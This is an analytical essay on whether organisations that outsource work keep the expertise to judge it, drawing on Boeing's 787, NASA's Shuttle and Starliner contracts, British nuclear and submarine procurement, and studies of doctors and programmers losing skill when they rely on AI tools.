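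Hart-Smith proposes keeping quality staff, and sometimes technical staff, at the supplier's site, and keeping enough production in-house for future engineers to learn from. He mentions a German aerospace factory that took on work from other industries to keep all the skills it needed to build space structures, which had only a small market.

Hart-Smith's point about specifications is convincing because it explains how a firm could lose the skill just as its need for that skill grows. The examples of failed inspection are weaker evidence. He does not say how often inspectors missed errors, and these inspectors worked for companies that still built aircraft. They may have known the work very well but been careless or short of time. The paper is mainly an argument about costs and profits by someone who wanted Boeing to outsource less.

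### Can judgement outlive practice?

The best case that a firm can judge work without doing it comes from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans. They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about the work as its practitioners do. Collins and Evans (2015) argue in *Expertise Revisited I* that a person can acquire a practitioner's understanding through conversation alone, though not a practitioner's skill.

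Collins developed the idea while studying physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time. He never built their equipment or did their calculations. But after several years of going to their conferences and talking to them, he found that he could discuss the technical problems fluently.

According to *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (Collins, 2016), this kind of expertise is enough for sound technical judgements. Managers of large projects rely on it to choose between technologies without doing the daily technical work on any of them. Reviewers of scientific papers often judge methods they have never used. Even the physicists each practise only one or two narrow specialities and coordinate with everyone else by talking.

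If Collins is right, a truck maker could close its welding shop and still have people who can judge welds, but those people would have to spend years among welders. Collins and Evans stress that nobody can get interactional expertise from classes or reading, because much of what practitioners know is tacit. They also suggest that this expertise fades or becomes distorted without regular contact with practitioners, although they say this still needs testing. A buyer would therefore depend on its suppliers to let its engineers into their factories and talk openly with them.

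Two critics, Ribeiro and Lima, think that conversation is not enough and that deep understanding has to come from practice. They distinguish between people who only talk with practitioners, people who also watch them, and people who do the work themselves. In *A thousand words is worth a picture*, Collins and Evans (2016) reply that all three can eventually reach the same fluency, but they agree that watching makes learning more efficient. This gives a buyer good reason to send engineers to the factory as well as to meetings.

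### The imitation game

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with an imitation game, which they adapted from Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a person. A judge who belongs to a group sends written questions to two hidden people. One also belongs to the group and answers naturally, while the other pretends to belong. If the judge can't tell them apart, the pretender probably understands the group well. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, say that judges typically ask six to eight questions.

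The first games included colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch. *Experiments with interactional expertise* reports that people could be distinguished from a group's full members by the way they talked unless they had spent enough time with the group. In a similar experiment, blind people were better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind. The theory predicts this, since blind people spend their lives talking with sighted people, while most sighted people rarely talk to anyone who is blind.

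Collins himself passed as a gravitational-wave physicist after nearly a decade in the field, but the organisers had banned mathematical questions, edited the answers to remove signs of personal style, and had the judges concentrate on the substance. These rules were sensible for a test of conversation, but the test didn't cover checking calculations, which a buyer's engineer often has to do.

Arsal and colleagues changed the game to make it easier to analyse. In the original study of blindness, judges asked different questions, some probably harder than others. Some participants also played more than one role, but the analysis treated their answers as independent. In the new version, eight blind and eight sighted people described what they thought about when crossing a street, once truthfully and once while pretending to belong to the other group. Judges then read or heard the transcripts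 one at a time and decided whether each was genuine.

Some of the judges were sighted specialists who worked in the education and rehabilitation of blind people. They are the closest equivalent in these experiments to a buyer's inspector, because they had to judge accounts of an experience they had never had. Arsal and colleagues expected them to recognise genuine blind speakers better than other sighted people. The researchers conclude that the results are evidence that people can acquire a group's tacit knowledge by spending time with it.

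The blind speakers were 47 years old on average and the sighted ones 27, so judges may have picked up differences in age as well as sight. Recognising a genuine account is also easier without practice than recognising a dangerous one. A specialist might know at once that a speaker was blind, yet fail to notice that the speaker's way of crossing the street was unsafe.

### Does talking like an expert help to find faults?

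People do well in the imitation game by giving the answers practitioners would give. If most welders wrongly believed a certain flaw was harmless, a pretender who repeated the mistake would do well. But a buyer has to notice when the supplier is wrong, even when the supplier believes it is right.

The result of a game also depends on the judge's questions. Ribeiro and Lima made this criticism, and Collins and Evans now accept that the judge, the pretender and the genuine member all affect the outcome. A pretender may pass because the judge asked easy questions. Similarly, a manager at a supplier's factory who speaks confidently about quality may satisfy a visitor who doesn't know what to ask.

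One of Collins's own arguments is a better test of whether an outsider can find a weakness. In 2000 he challenged Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO project, over its plan to build gravitational-wave detectors four kilometres long. Noise can hide the tiny movements these detectors measure. Barish said a 40-metre prototype had already shown that the team could reduce the noise far enough, and that the new detectors' greater length would provide the rest of the sensitivity they needed.

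Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the full-sized detectors would need to have enough light. It had not. He then asked whether power recycling might produce noise that had not appeared in the prototype. Barish agreed that it might, but he regarded this as a technical problem that hard work would solve, not a fundamental obstacle.

Collins had found a difference between the test conditions and the conditions in which the equipment would have to work, and a buyer needs its engineers to find such differences. But he based his case on the arguments of Bob Spero, a dissatisfied LIGO scientist, so he may have been repeating a doubt that a practitioner had raised first. That would still be useful to a buyer, since an engineer who can follow a dispute among a supplier's staff may learn about a problem that the supplier's managers play down.

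Collins nevertheless concluded that interactional expertise was not enough for deciding how much noise the detectors would have, because the scientists had to act on the decision and take responsibility for it, while nothing depended on what he thought. That reason does not apply to a buyer, which has to decide whether to accept the part and will suffer if it fails. More worryingly, Collins later tried to work out some principles of the physicists' data analysis for himself and ended up in another heated argument. Collins and Evans describe the attempt as futile and perhaps misguided.

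This is only one person's experience, but it suggests that outsiders can learn to ask good questions sooner than they can learn to answer them. An engineer visiting a welding shop spends much of the visit asking such questions, but deciding whether a faint ultrasonic echo comes from a crack or from the shape of the joint takes a different skill.

An ultrasonic inspector can become very good at that skill by examining thousands of welds, without ever holding a torch. Collins and Evans make a similar point about sports coaches who do not play the sport. A coach watches many attempts and sees which ones succeed. An inspector needs the same kind of feedback, for example from cutting open some of the welds after inspecting them. A firm that accepts parts on the supplier's paperwork and never learns which ones later failed will have trouble training such inspectors, even if it used to make the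 parts itself.

### From knowing to controlling

A buyer that can recognise good work still has to get it from the supplier. In *Does peripheral knowledge complement control?*, Tiwana and Keil (2007) begin by asking why some firms keep investing in research in fields they have fully outsourced to specialised partners. A common explanation is that this "peripheral" knowledge helps the firm control its partner more effectively.

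Tiwana and Keil consider this question for outsourced software services, where a customer can control either the outcome or the process. Suppose a bank buys a payment program. If the bank controls the outcome, it sets tests the program has to pass, and someone at the bank has to think of the difficult cases, such as two payments leaving the same account at the same moment. If the bank controls the process, it may require a second programmer to review every change.

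A bank without programmers could impose either kind of control by copying a list of tests or required steps from another contract. But it would not know whether the tests covered the cases most likely to go wrong, or whether the second programmer had read the changes carefully or just signed the form. Technical knowledge could therefore help with both kinds of control. The bank can see for itself when a program fails a test, though, while it may never find out that a review was careless.

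Buyers probably find it hardest to judge things they rarely buy. In *Organizational capabilities and technology acquisition*, Flowers (2007) examines why firms "know less than they buy" when they acquire the high-technology equipment, systems and services their operations depend on. He points out that researchers have paid much more attention to how manufacturers buy parts for their products.

A carmaker orders brakes for every new model and learns from warranty claims which ones were bad. The same company may replace the computer system that runs its factory only once in fifteen years. By then, many of the people who chose the old system will have left, and those who remain will know more about running it than about choosing a new one. The machine-tool customer that demanded impossible accuracy, described in Fine and Whitney's paper, may have been in this position. So even if firms know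 more than they make when it comes to parts, the same may not be true of their production equipment.

### The Boeing 787

People often cite Boeing's 787 airliner as proof that a firm can outsource too much. Boeing relied on suppliers to design as well as build large sections of the aircraft. According to *An Integrated Outsourcing Framework*, the 787 became the longest-delayed programme in Boeing's history.

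*787 Dreamliner teaches Boeing costly lesson on outsourcing*, a Los Angeles Times opinion column that Crooks and Liars reposted in part, blames the plane's problems on a short-sighted view of outsourcing as a way to save money. The column says that Boeing used to give its suppliers detailed blueprints, but for the 787 it gave them less detailed specifications and had them draw up their own blueprints. Some suppliers then passed the engineering on to subcontractors. Some sections did not fit together, and some suppliers could not produce enough, so critical parts were missing when Boeing needed them.

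Hart-Smith had warned about several of these problems in a 2001 paper. The paper was controversial, but the engineers and managers who first heard it received it well, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003). Jim Albaugh, who later ran Boeing's commercial aircraft business, called it "pretty prescient" in an interview reproduced in the blog post *More on Boeing's 787 design process* (2013). He also said "We went too much with outsourcing" in another passage, quoted by Daily Kos.

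Albaugh's admission carries some weight because it was embarrassing for the company. He agreed that Boeing outsourced too much, but he did not say that its engineers could no longer judge their suppliers' work. Hart-Smith wrote about the DC-10 and other earlier aircraft, and he was mainly worried that suppliers would make the profits while Boeing paid for the overruns.

His paper also describes sections that did not fit for a different reason. Boeing's plant in Wichita used to build the fuselage of the older 737s in three pieces and send them to Seattle, where they were always out of line. For the next generation of the aircraft, Wichita joined the pieces before shipping them, and engineers redesigned the joints so that workers could adjust them. The misalignment came from a design that did not suit the way Boeing had divided the work, not from outsourcing, since both plants were part of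 Boeing.

The trouble with the 787 has at least three other explanations. One is the contracts, under which major suppliers shared the cost and risk of development, giving them a reason to save on engineering. Hart-Smith reports that when Douglas planned an earlier airliner, the MD-12, almost all the potential suppliers said they would prefer to be ordinary subcontractors. They evidently did not think sharing the risk was a good deal, and the suppliers who accepted those terms on the 787 may not have been the ones best able to do the work.

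Another explanation is the schedule. When a company has promised airlines delivery dates, its engineers may have to accept a design before they have finished checking it, even if they know what to look for. A tight schedule would also help explain why suppliers fell behind on production, which may have had nothing to do with Boeing's knowledge.

Boeing also changed several things at once on the 787. The fuselage was made largely of carbon-fibre composite, electrical systems did work that compressed air from the engines had done on earlier airliners, and suppliers had new responsibilities for design. Any of these changes could have caused delays by itself, and together they would have made the source of a problem harder to find. This explanation is partly compatible with the one about lost knowledge, because Takeishi found that a buyer's knowledge mattered most when the technology was new.

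Kuhlmann, Reinhold and colleagues studied outsourcing at Embraer, Bombardier, Airbus and Boeing, and found that results ranged from great success to severe delays and lower quality. Outsourcing alone therefore can't explain what happened to the 787. But four companies are too few to separate the effects of knowledge, contracts and new technology.

The 787 is an imperfect example of a firm judging work it could no longer do, because Boeing was still designing and building other airliners and had supplied detailed blueprints for earlier aircraft. It may have failed to use knowledge it still had, as Fiat did. To find out, researchers would need records of what Boeing's engineers said about the suppliers' designs before the sections arrived. If the engineers noticed the problems but could not get them fixed, the contracts or the schedule were probably to blame. If they approved the designs without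 noticing anything wrong, the case that Boeing had lost the ability to judge the work would be much stronger.

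## How much must a public buyer such as NASA know about its contractors' work?

Companies rarely publish what their engineers thought of a supplier's design before it failed, but public agencies sometimes have to, especially after an accident. NASA spent 87 per cent of its 15-billion-dollar budget on contracts in 2003, according to Government Executive's *Report spawns rethinking about NASA's reliance on contractors* (2003). Investigators have twice examined in public how well the agency understood its contractors' work.

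A public buyer may also be in a harder position than a carmaker. NASA orders a new kind of crew capsule perhaps once in a generation, and only a few firms can build one. NASA therefore gets little practice at choosing contractors and cannot easily switch to another.

### Smart buyers

The political scientist Donald Kettl set out the idea of the smart buyer in his book *Sharing Power* (1993). American governments had been hiring private firms in the hope that competition would make work cheaper and better. According to a summary by the publisher, Brookings, Kettl found that governments rarely bought in truly competitive markets, so contracting had often made inefficiency worse. He argued that government had to know what it wanted and get better at judging what it had bought.

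Kelman, a scholar of public procurement, took up the idea almost a decade later. In his view, an agency doesn't need to know how to produce what it buys, but it must be good at specifying its requirements and choosing a suitable contract with the right incentives, selecting the right supplier, and administering the contract. He regards these skills as different from those needed to make computers or build schools.

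The American armed services have instead used "smart buyer" to mean the scientists and engineers in their own research organisations, whose specialised knowledge helps to plan and run weapons programmes. A contract specialist can write a bonus for an on-time launch into a contract, but someone with technical knowledge has to judge whether the rocket is ready.

Kelman's view is more convincing for purchases such as computers and school buildings. Many organisations buy these, so an agency can find out what other customers got for their money. NASA could not do this for the Space Shuttle, because nobody else had ever bought one.

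### Insight and oversight

NASA distinguishes two ways of supervising a contractor, insight and oversight. Its engineering rules define insight as monitoring the contractor's work against agreed measures and milestones, which can mean anything from reading quarterly reports to doing detailed reviews. Under oversight, NASA may also reject the contractor's decisions, and the contractor cannot proceed until the two have settled the disagreement.

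Suppose a contractor has tested a fuel valve only at room temperature. Under insight, a NASA engineer who reads the test report can point out that the valve will get much colder in space, but the contractor can proceed anyway. Under oversight, the engineer can withhold approval until the contractor has tested the valve in the cold.

Oversight takes more staff, because work stops whenever nobody is free to approve the next step. It also makes NASA partly responsible for the design. Insight takes fewer people, but they need to be at least as good as those doing oversight. They can read only some of the documents, so they have to guess where trouble is likely, and then persuade a contractor they cannot overrule. An agency that cuts its staff and keeps only the less experienced engineers may therefore be unable to do either.

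### The Shuttle contract of 1996

During the Apollo programme, NASA's engineers drew on their own research, testing and hands-on engineering to supervise contractors. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, set up after the Space Shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, describes how the agency changed in the 1990s. Over a decade, the Shuttle budget lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power. NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, also wanted to move its engineers from running the Shuttle to working on the space station and Mars exploration.

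In 1995 an advisory committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early spaceflight, called the Shuttle mature and reliable and said it could operate with considerably less NASA oversight. NASA was then managing 86 Shuttle operations contracts with 56 firms, and the committee wanted a single company to take over. NASA chose United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Rockwell, and signed the contract in October 1996.

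The company inspected and modified the Shuttles, put their main elements together, planned missions and trained astronauts. NASA's own employees had previously done some of the inspections and the integration work, so the agency gave up part of the systems integrator's job as well as routine work. NASA still owned the Shuttles, managed the overall safety process and decided whether to launch. It was also supposed to audit the company and gain technical insight into its work.

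José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, had objected in a letter to President Clinton. He explained that NASA kept two teams of engineers at Kennedy, one from the government and one from the contractor, to check each other's work. He admitted the arrangement was expensive but thought it was the main reason for the Shuttle's success. NASA's safety advisory panel also warned that calling the Shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps."

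The board's workforce figures show how far NASA's own Shuttle staff shrank.

| Shuttle workforce | 1993 | 1996 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA civil servants | 3,781 | 2,596 | 1,718 |
| Contractors' employees | 26,310 | 21,029 | 15,744 |
| Contractors' employees per civil servant | 7.0 | 8.1 | 9.2 |

More than half of the fall in NASA's staff numbers came before the new contract could have had much effect, so budget cuts contributed at least as much as the contract did. But the contract made the remaining engineers' task harder, because they now had to follow work that some of them had previously done themselves.

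The contract saved less than NASA had hoped, partly because NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed to keep its contracts for the engines, boosters and fuel tank out of the deal. Supporters had predicted savings of $500 million to $1 billion a year by the early 2000s. By one estimate, the contract saved a little over $1 billion in total during its first six years.

After two close calls on a flight in July 1999, Goldin appointed a team to assess the Shuttle. The team reported in March 2000 that some important technical areas were "one-deep", presumably meaning that each depended on a single expert. It wanted NASA to add its own employees rather than contractors, and to have its safety staff oversee work independently again instead of just auditing it. NASA had by then concluded that the cuts had gone too far, and it announced that it would hire several hundred people for its human spaceflight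 centres.

Some managers thought NASA should instead transfer more of the work. Ron Dittemore, who ran the Shuttle programme, thought that dividing the skills between NASA and the company worked badly and that NASA would probably never recover the responsibilities it had transferred. In 2001 he proposed moving another 700 to 900 NASA employees, including astronauts and flight directors, into a private organisation. NASA's main job in Shuttle operations would then have been to audit safety independently. This would have reunited the skills, but it is hard to see where NASA would have found capable auditors after the first generation retired.

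### Did the missing engineers matter to Columbia?

Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. Debris had hit Shuttles on dozens of earlier missions without doing serious harm, and Government Executive reported that the board investigating the accident accused NASA of becoming complacent as a result. Some engineers were worried enough during the flight to ask for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them.

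The Columbia accident is therefore weak evidence that NASA knew too little about its contractors' work. NASA knew about the foam, and some of the people who understood the danger could not get managers to act. The contract also did not create the agency's poor communication and inadequate safety oversight. The commission that investigated the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in 1986 had already found both problems.

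The cuts could still have made such an accident more likely. An engineer who is the only expert on a system has nobody to check a concern with and little time to investigate it. But the board's staffing figures cannot show how much difference a few hundred more engineers would have made.

### Buying a ride into space

The last Shuttle flew in 2011. To replace it, NASA decided to buy transport from companies that would design and own their spacecraft. In 2014 it awarded fixed-price contracts worth $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX, according to *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Under a fixed-price contract, the company bears most of any cost overrun. NASA still had to certify that each spacecraft was safe for its astronauts.

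SpaceX's capsule, Crew Dragon, first carried astronauts in 2020 and has flown regularly since. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, had trouble from the start. It first flew in December 2019, without a crew. According to the news site NASASpaceflight (2026), a clock error made it fire its thrusters too often, use up much of its propellant and enter the wrong orbit. Ten thrusters also failed during that flight. In 2021 engineers called off the second launch because 13 of 24 valves would not open, and when the capsule flew in 2022, three thrusters failed.

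A joint NASA and Boeing team reviewed the 2019 flight. According to NASA, the team examined two software coding errors and an unexpected loss of communication, and found organisational as well as technical problems in Boeing's work. NASA officials admitted in 2020 that they had also checked Boeing's software less closely than that of SpaceX, whose methods were new to them. A buyer with limited staff has to choose which work to check closely, and NASA had trusted the supplier whose methods it knew best.

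In June 2024 Starliner took two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station. As it approached, five thrusters failed and the capsule could no longer move forward to dock. Engineers got four of them working again. The trip should have lasted about eight days, but the astronauts stayed on the station until March 2025, when a Crew Dragon brought them home.

### What the Starliner investigators found

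NASA released an independent team's report on the flight in February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) lists the three root causes the report identified. NASA had taken a "hands-off approach" early in the programme and did not know enough about the spacecraft. Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate. NASA managers were so keen to have two successful suppliers that they accepted greater risks.

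NASA's early approach sometimes gave it less than insight. Under the agreements that governed part of the development, its teams could not comment on the design at key stages or require Boeing to address the comments they did submit, according to a passage of the report that the space writer Zimmerman quotes in *NASA on Starliner*. Under those terms, the engineer in the valve example could have read the test report but not commented on it.

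Closer supervision might have caught one design flaw in the Starliner capsule. A capsule returns to Earth by firing its engines to slow down and drop out of orbit. Starliner was supposed to be able to do this even after two failures in its propulsion system, but it couldn't. The space news site SpaceQ (2026) reproduces the investigators' finding that the flaw dated from early development and that nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed flight. An engineer with the design drawings could have found it without a flight test by considering each pair of failures and working out what would still function.

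NASA supervised Boeing lightly, and the investigators found that Boeing in turn relied on subcontractors without supervising them enough, which left gaps in the testing of the hardware. A buyer can leave integration to its main contractor, but it still has to find out whether the contractor is doing it.

NASA also accepted a risk that it knew about. Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than the limits to which Boeing had qualified them, and NASA went ahead with the 2024 flight without resolving the problem. Some people the investigators interviewed felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. An agency with little data of its own will struggle to show that a capsule is unsafe, so this burden of proof made NASA's lack of insight more dangerous.

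Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, called decision-making and leadership more troubling than the hardware. He also said that NASA had lacked the knowledge to certify the capsule with confidence and had applied insight and oversight inconsistently. Isaacman had flown twice on SpaceX's capsule and had no part in the decisions he criticised, so he had little reason to defend them. But the investigators had finished their report before he took office.

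After reviewing the flight data and testing thrusters on the ground in New Mexico, NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty. During the descent another thruster failed, this one in the crew module, and the investigators concluded that losing the one remaining backup would have killed a crew. So NASA still had engineers who could recognise an unsafe vehicle, but they did so only after two astronauts had flown in it.

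### The case for light supervision

Zimmerman draws a different lesson from the report. He blames Boeing, because SpaceX had the same freedom and built a capsule that works. He thinks NASA should buy from better companies instead of going back to close supervision, which in his view has failed repeatedly.

The figures partly support this argument. SpaceX's contract was worth 38 per cent less than Boeing's, and its capsule carried astronauts four years before Boeing's Starliner did. Boeing has also had to absorb most of its extra costs, which passed two billion dollars in 2025. Under the older kind of contract, which paid a firm's costs plus a profit, the government would probably have paid much of that. Isaacman estimated that Starliner's troubled flight cost the government roughly 200 million dollars.

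Closer supervision doesn't guarantee a good result either. NASA owns much of the design of its Moon rocket, the Space Launch System, and supervises the subcontractors more directly, as SpaceQ notes. The rocket first flew in 2022, about six years after the date Congress set. NASA also lost the shuttle Challenger ten years before it signed the contract with United Space Alliance.

Having two suppliers also gave NASA some protection, since it could send a Crew Dragon to fetch the astronauts. A buyer of standard parts gets the same advantage from competition. But a second supplier can't help people aboard a capsule that fails before it reaches the station.

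SpaceX's success shows that light supervision can work with a capable supplier, but not that light supervision made the supplier capable. NASA also influenced SpaceX's work. Its engineers paid more attention to SpaceX's software than to Boeing's. According to a 2019 interview with SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, cited in a reader's comment under Zimmerman's post, NASA's certification requirements led the company to land its capsule with parachutes instead of engines, and NASA had it cut the seats from seven to four. Neither SpaceX's capsule nor Boeing's met the original target of flying in 2017.

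The advice to buy from good companies also works only if the buyer can identify them beforehand. In 2014 Boeing had far more experience of human spaceflight than SpaceX, and NASA agreed to pay Boeing more. A buyer that knows little about the work has to rely on reputation, and in this case Boeing's reputation was misleading.

### Bringing the engineers back

Two weeks before the Starliner report came out, Isaacman ordered NASA to restore its own expertise. *Isaacman Wants to Restore NASA’s Core Competencies* (2026) prints his directive in full. In it, he says that reliance on contractors has weakened the agency and adds well over a billion dollars a year in overhead, but he does not show how he arrived at this figure. Contractors made up three-quarters of NASA's staff, according to Straight Arrow News' *Why NASA wants to own its brilliance once again*.

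The directive gave NASA's managers 30 days to identify expertise the agency lacked or had outsourced, and propose which jobs and work to bring in-house. Other offices had 60 days to plan the change. Contractors would mainly do short-term and specialised work outside NASA's core skills.

Several of the measures resemble how manufacturers keep knowledge of parts they buy. NASA was to place some of its employees with industry partners, much as Japanese carmakers exchange engineers with suppliers. Each NASA centre was to plan a workshop for building prototypes. Future contracts were to give NASA the drawings, software and tools to repair equipment itself. NASA had tried something similar in the 1990s, when it began developing the X-38 crew rescue vehicle in-house, partly to give young engineers practical experience.

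The changes have begun to reach the people who check contractors' work. In May 2026 the director of NASA's Goddard centre wrote to staff about moving important jobs into the civil service at a West Virginia facility that specialises in independent checks of software (NASA Watch, *NASA Wallops/ NASA IV&V*, 2026). Under a wider reorganisation, NASA also gave its associate administrator, its highest-ranking civil servant, the additional role of chief engineer.

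It is too early to say whether this will make NASA a better buyer. In 2025, about 4,000 of its 17,500 employees accepted offers to resign or retire early, so some of the new staff will only replace knowledge that the agency has just lost. Hiring contractors' engineers is probably the quickest way to rebuild a team, because they bring their knowledge with them. But unless the contract for the next capsule allows it, they will have no more influence over its design than NASA's engineers had over Starliner's.

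### Britain's intelligent customers

NASA decides how much it needs to know. The operator of a British nuclear site has less choice, because it is legally responsible for safety even when contractors do the work. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the operator to be an "intelligent customer". The operator must know what work it needs and why, specify that work, supervise it, and technically review the results before, during and after the job. It must also have enough qualified and experienced staff of its own to do this.

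If an operator pays a contractor to design and install a new cooling pump, the operator's engineers have to know how much water the reactor needs in an emergency. They also have to notice if the new pump would draw more power than the backup generators can supply, because the pump maker might never think to ask about the generators. They don't have to know how to cast the pump's casing. In the terms used for manufacturers, the rule requires the operator to have architectural knowledge of its own plant and enough component knowledge to review a contractor's design.

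This is a stricter minimum than Kelman's, and the regulator can question an operator's staffing before anything has gone wrong. At NASA, the 1995 warnings came from an employee and an advisory panel, and neither could stop the contract. But the British rule is hard to enforce, because an inspector can count an operator's engineers more easily than test their judgement. The rule also does not settle whether engineers can supervise work they have never done.

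In British submarine building, skills lapsed at both the buyer and the contractor. The research organisation RAND studied the Astute class of nuclear-powered submarines in *Learning from Experience* (Schank and colleagues, 2011). Britain went so long without designing a submarine after the previous class, the Vanguard, that the shipyard lost many of its experienced designers. During the same period, the Ministry of Defence cut its own technical staff and gave its main contractor most of the responsibility for the design.

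The first Astute was years late and well over budget. The contractor had to get help from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, and the ministry became more closely involved again. The ministry had agreed a price in advance, but this gave it less protection than NASA had with Starliner. It needed the submarines and had no other British builder, so it paid more.

The case can't show how much of the delay a better-informed ministry would have prevented, because the contractor had also lost skills and was learning to use new design software. But it suggests that a buyer should be most careful about cutting its own experts when the contractor has not done similar work for years. Electric Boat could help because the United States had kept designing submarines. If nobody else had kept the skill, Britain would have had to rebuild it by trial and error.

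The arrangements in these cases demand different things of the buyer's own staff.

| Arrangement | What the buyer's staff must be able to do | Power to stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| Kelman's smart buyer | Set requirements and incentives, choose a supplier, administer the contract | Depends on the contract |
| Shuttle contract, 1996 | Audit the company, follow its technical work, manage the overall safety process | NASA could refuse to launch |
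| Early Starliner development | Follow the design and later judge the finished capsule | None at key design stages, but NASA could refuse to fly its crew |
| NASA oversight | Judge the contractor's decisions as it makes them | NASA can reject a decision |
| British nuclear sites | Know what work is needed, specify it, supervise it and review it technically | The operator must keep control |

Being able to judge the finished product, the smallest requirement in the table, was not enough for Starliner. By the time the capsule was ready for a crew, Boeing had built it around a flaw from early development, and both NASA and Boeing had strong reasons to fly. NASA needed to have engineers who could follow the design while it was still cheap to change, and to let them speak up.

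None of these arrangements specifies how many engineers are enough. The complaint about one-deep areas at NASA suggests a rough minimum of two people who understand each critical system. A buyer with only one cannot send that expert to the contractor's factory and still have someone at home who can question what the expert reports.

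## Do people who hand work to AI keep the knowledge needed to check it?

Firms now hand work to AI systems as well as to suppliers. A programmer can ask an AI system for code, and a doctor can have software search an image for signs of disease. Someone usually still has to check the result, but that person gets less practice doing the work.

A firm could lose the ability to check AI's work in three ways. Experienced people may get out of practice. Newcomers may never acquire the skill, because AI does the tasks they would have learned from. Or the firm may hire fewer juniors, leaving nobody to replace the experts when they retire.

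### Experienced doctors without the software

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video. A doctor who can find adenomas unaided can also notice the ones the software misses, so this skill is close to the one needed to check the software.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether doctors used the software. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 done without the software in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4 to 22.4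 per cent. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. "If I lose the skills, how am I going to spot the errors?" one doctor asked in The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?*

The Polish doctors are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and focused when they work without it. A small eye-tracking study mentioned in the New York Times found that doctors using AI looked less at the edges of the image. The Polish doctors may therefore have lost a habit of attention, which is probably easier to recover than knowledge.

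The doctors may also have lost no skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists objections published by other researchers: the patients examined before and after the doctors began using AI differed, nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking, and two other measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the number of advanced adenomas, did not fall significantly.

The last objection is only partly convincing. Adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. This is consistent with the main result, though it could be due to chance. Advanced adenomas did not fall, but they were rare.

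The missing times are a more serious problem. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may simply have been working faster. Even with the software on, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. That difference could be chance, but a change in the patients or the pace of work would also explain it.

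### A Norwegian study that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The study covered 5,013 colonoscopies and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth, not always an adenoma) of at least five millimetres.

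| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, the group did about as well as it had at the start, once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors. Three of the doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest gain or loss.

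For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 per cent lower after the software than before it, though the true change could lie anywhere from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. The Polish estimate was 31 per cent lower. The Norwegian result makes a drop that large unlikely for these doctors, but a smaller drop remains plausible. The software never improved their results, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

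Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation, that the loss may be temporary. If so, it would show up in the Polish doctors, who were still using the software on other days, and fade in the Norwegians, who had given it up. This would reassure a hospital that stops using AI, but not one that uses it most days and relies on its doctors when the system is down.

Other colonoscopy studies have been more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues cite research by Okumura and others in which unaided detection did not decline over three years, though doctors may improve anyway in that time. An editorial on that research, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called it a reassuring signal. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with the software did better in later examinations than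 those who trained without it, but the study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one.

### Programmers learning something new

The evidence about people who are still learning is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Half had an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

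The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those without it. This is about 15 percentage points, although the paper reports 17 per cent. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, which is fairly large and would rarely arise by chance. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. Four of the 26 people without AI failed to finish the second task in time, but their group still learned more.

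The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors in code, the skill a checker needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI became better at debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. The researchers had not planned to compare types of question, so this result is more tentative than the overall one.

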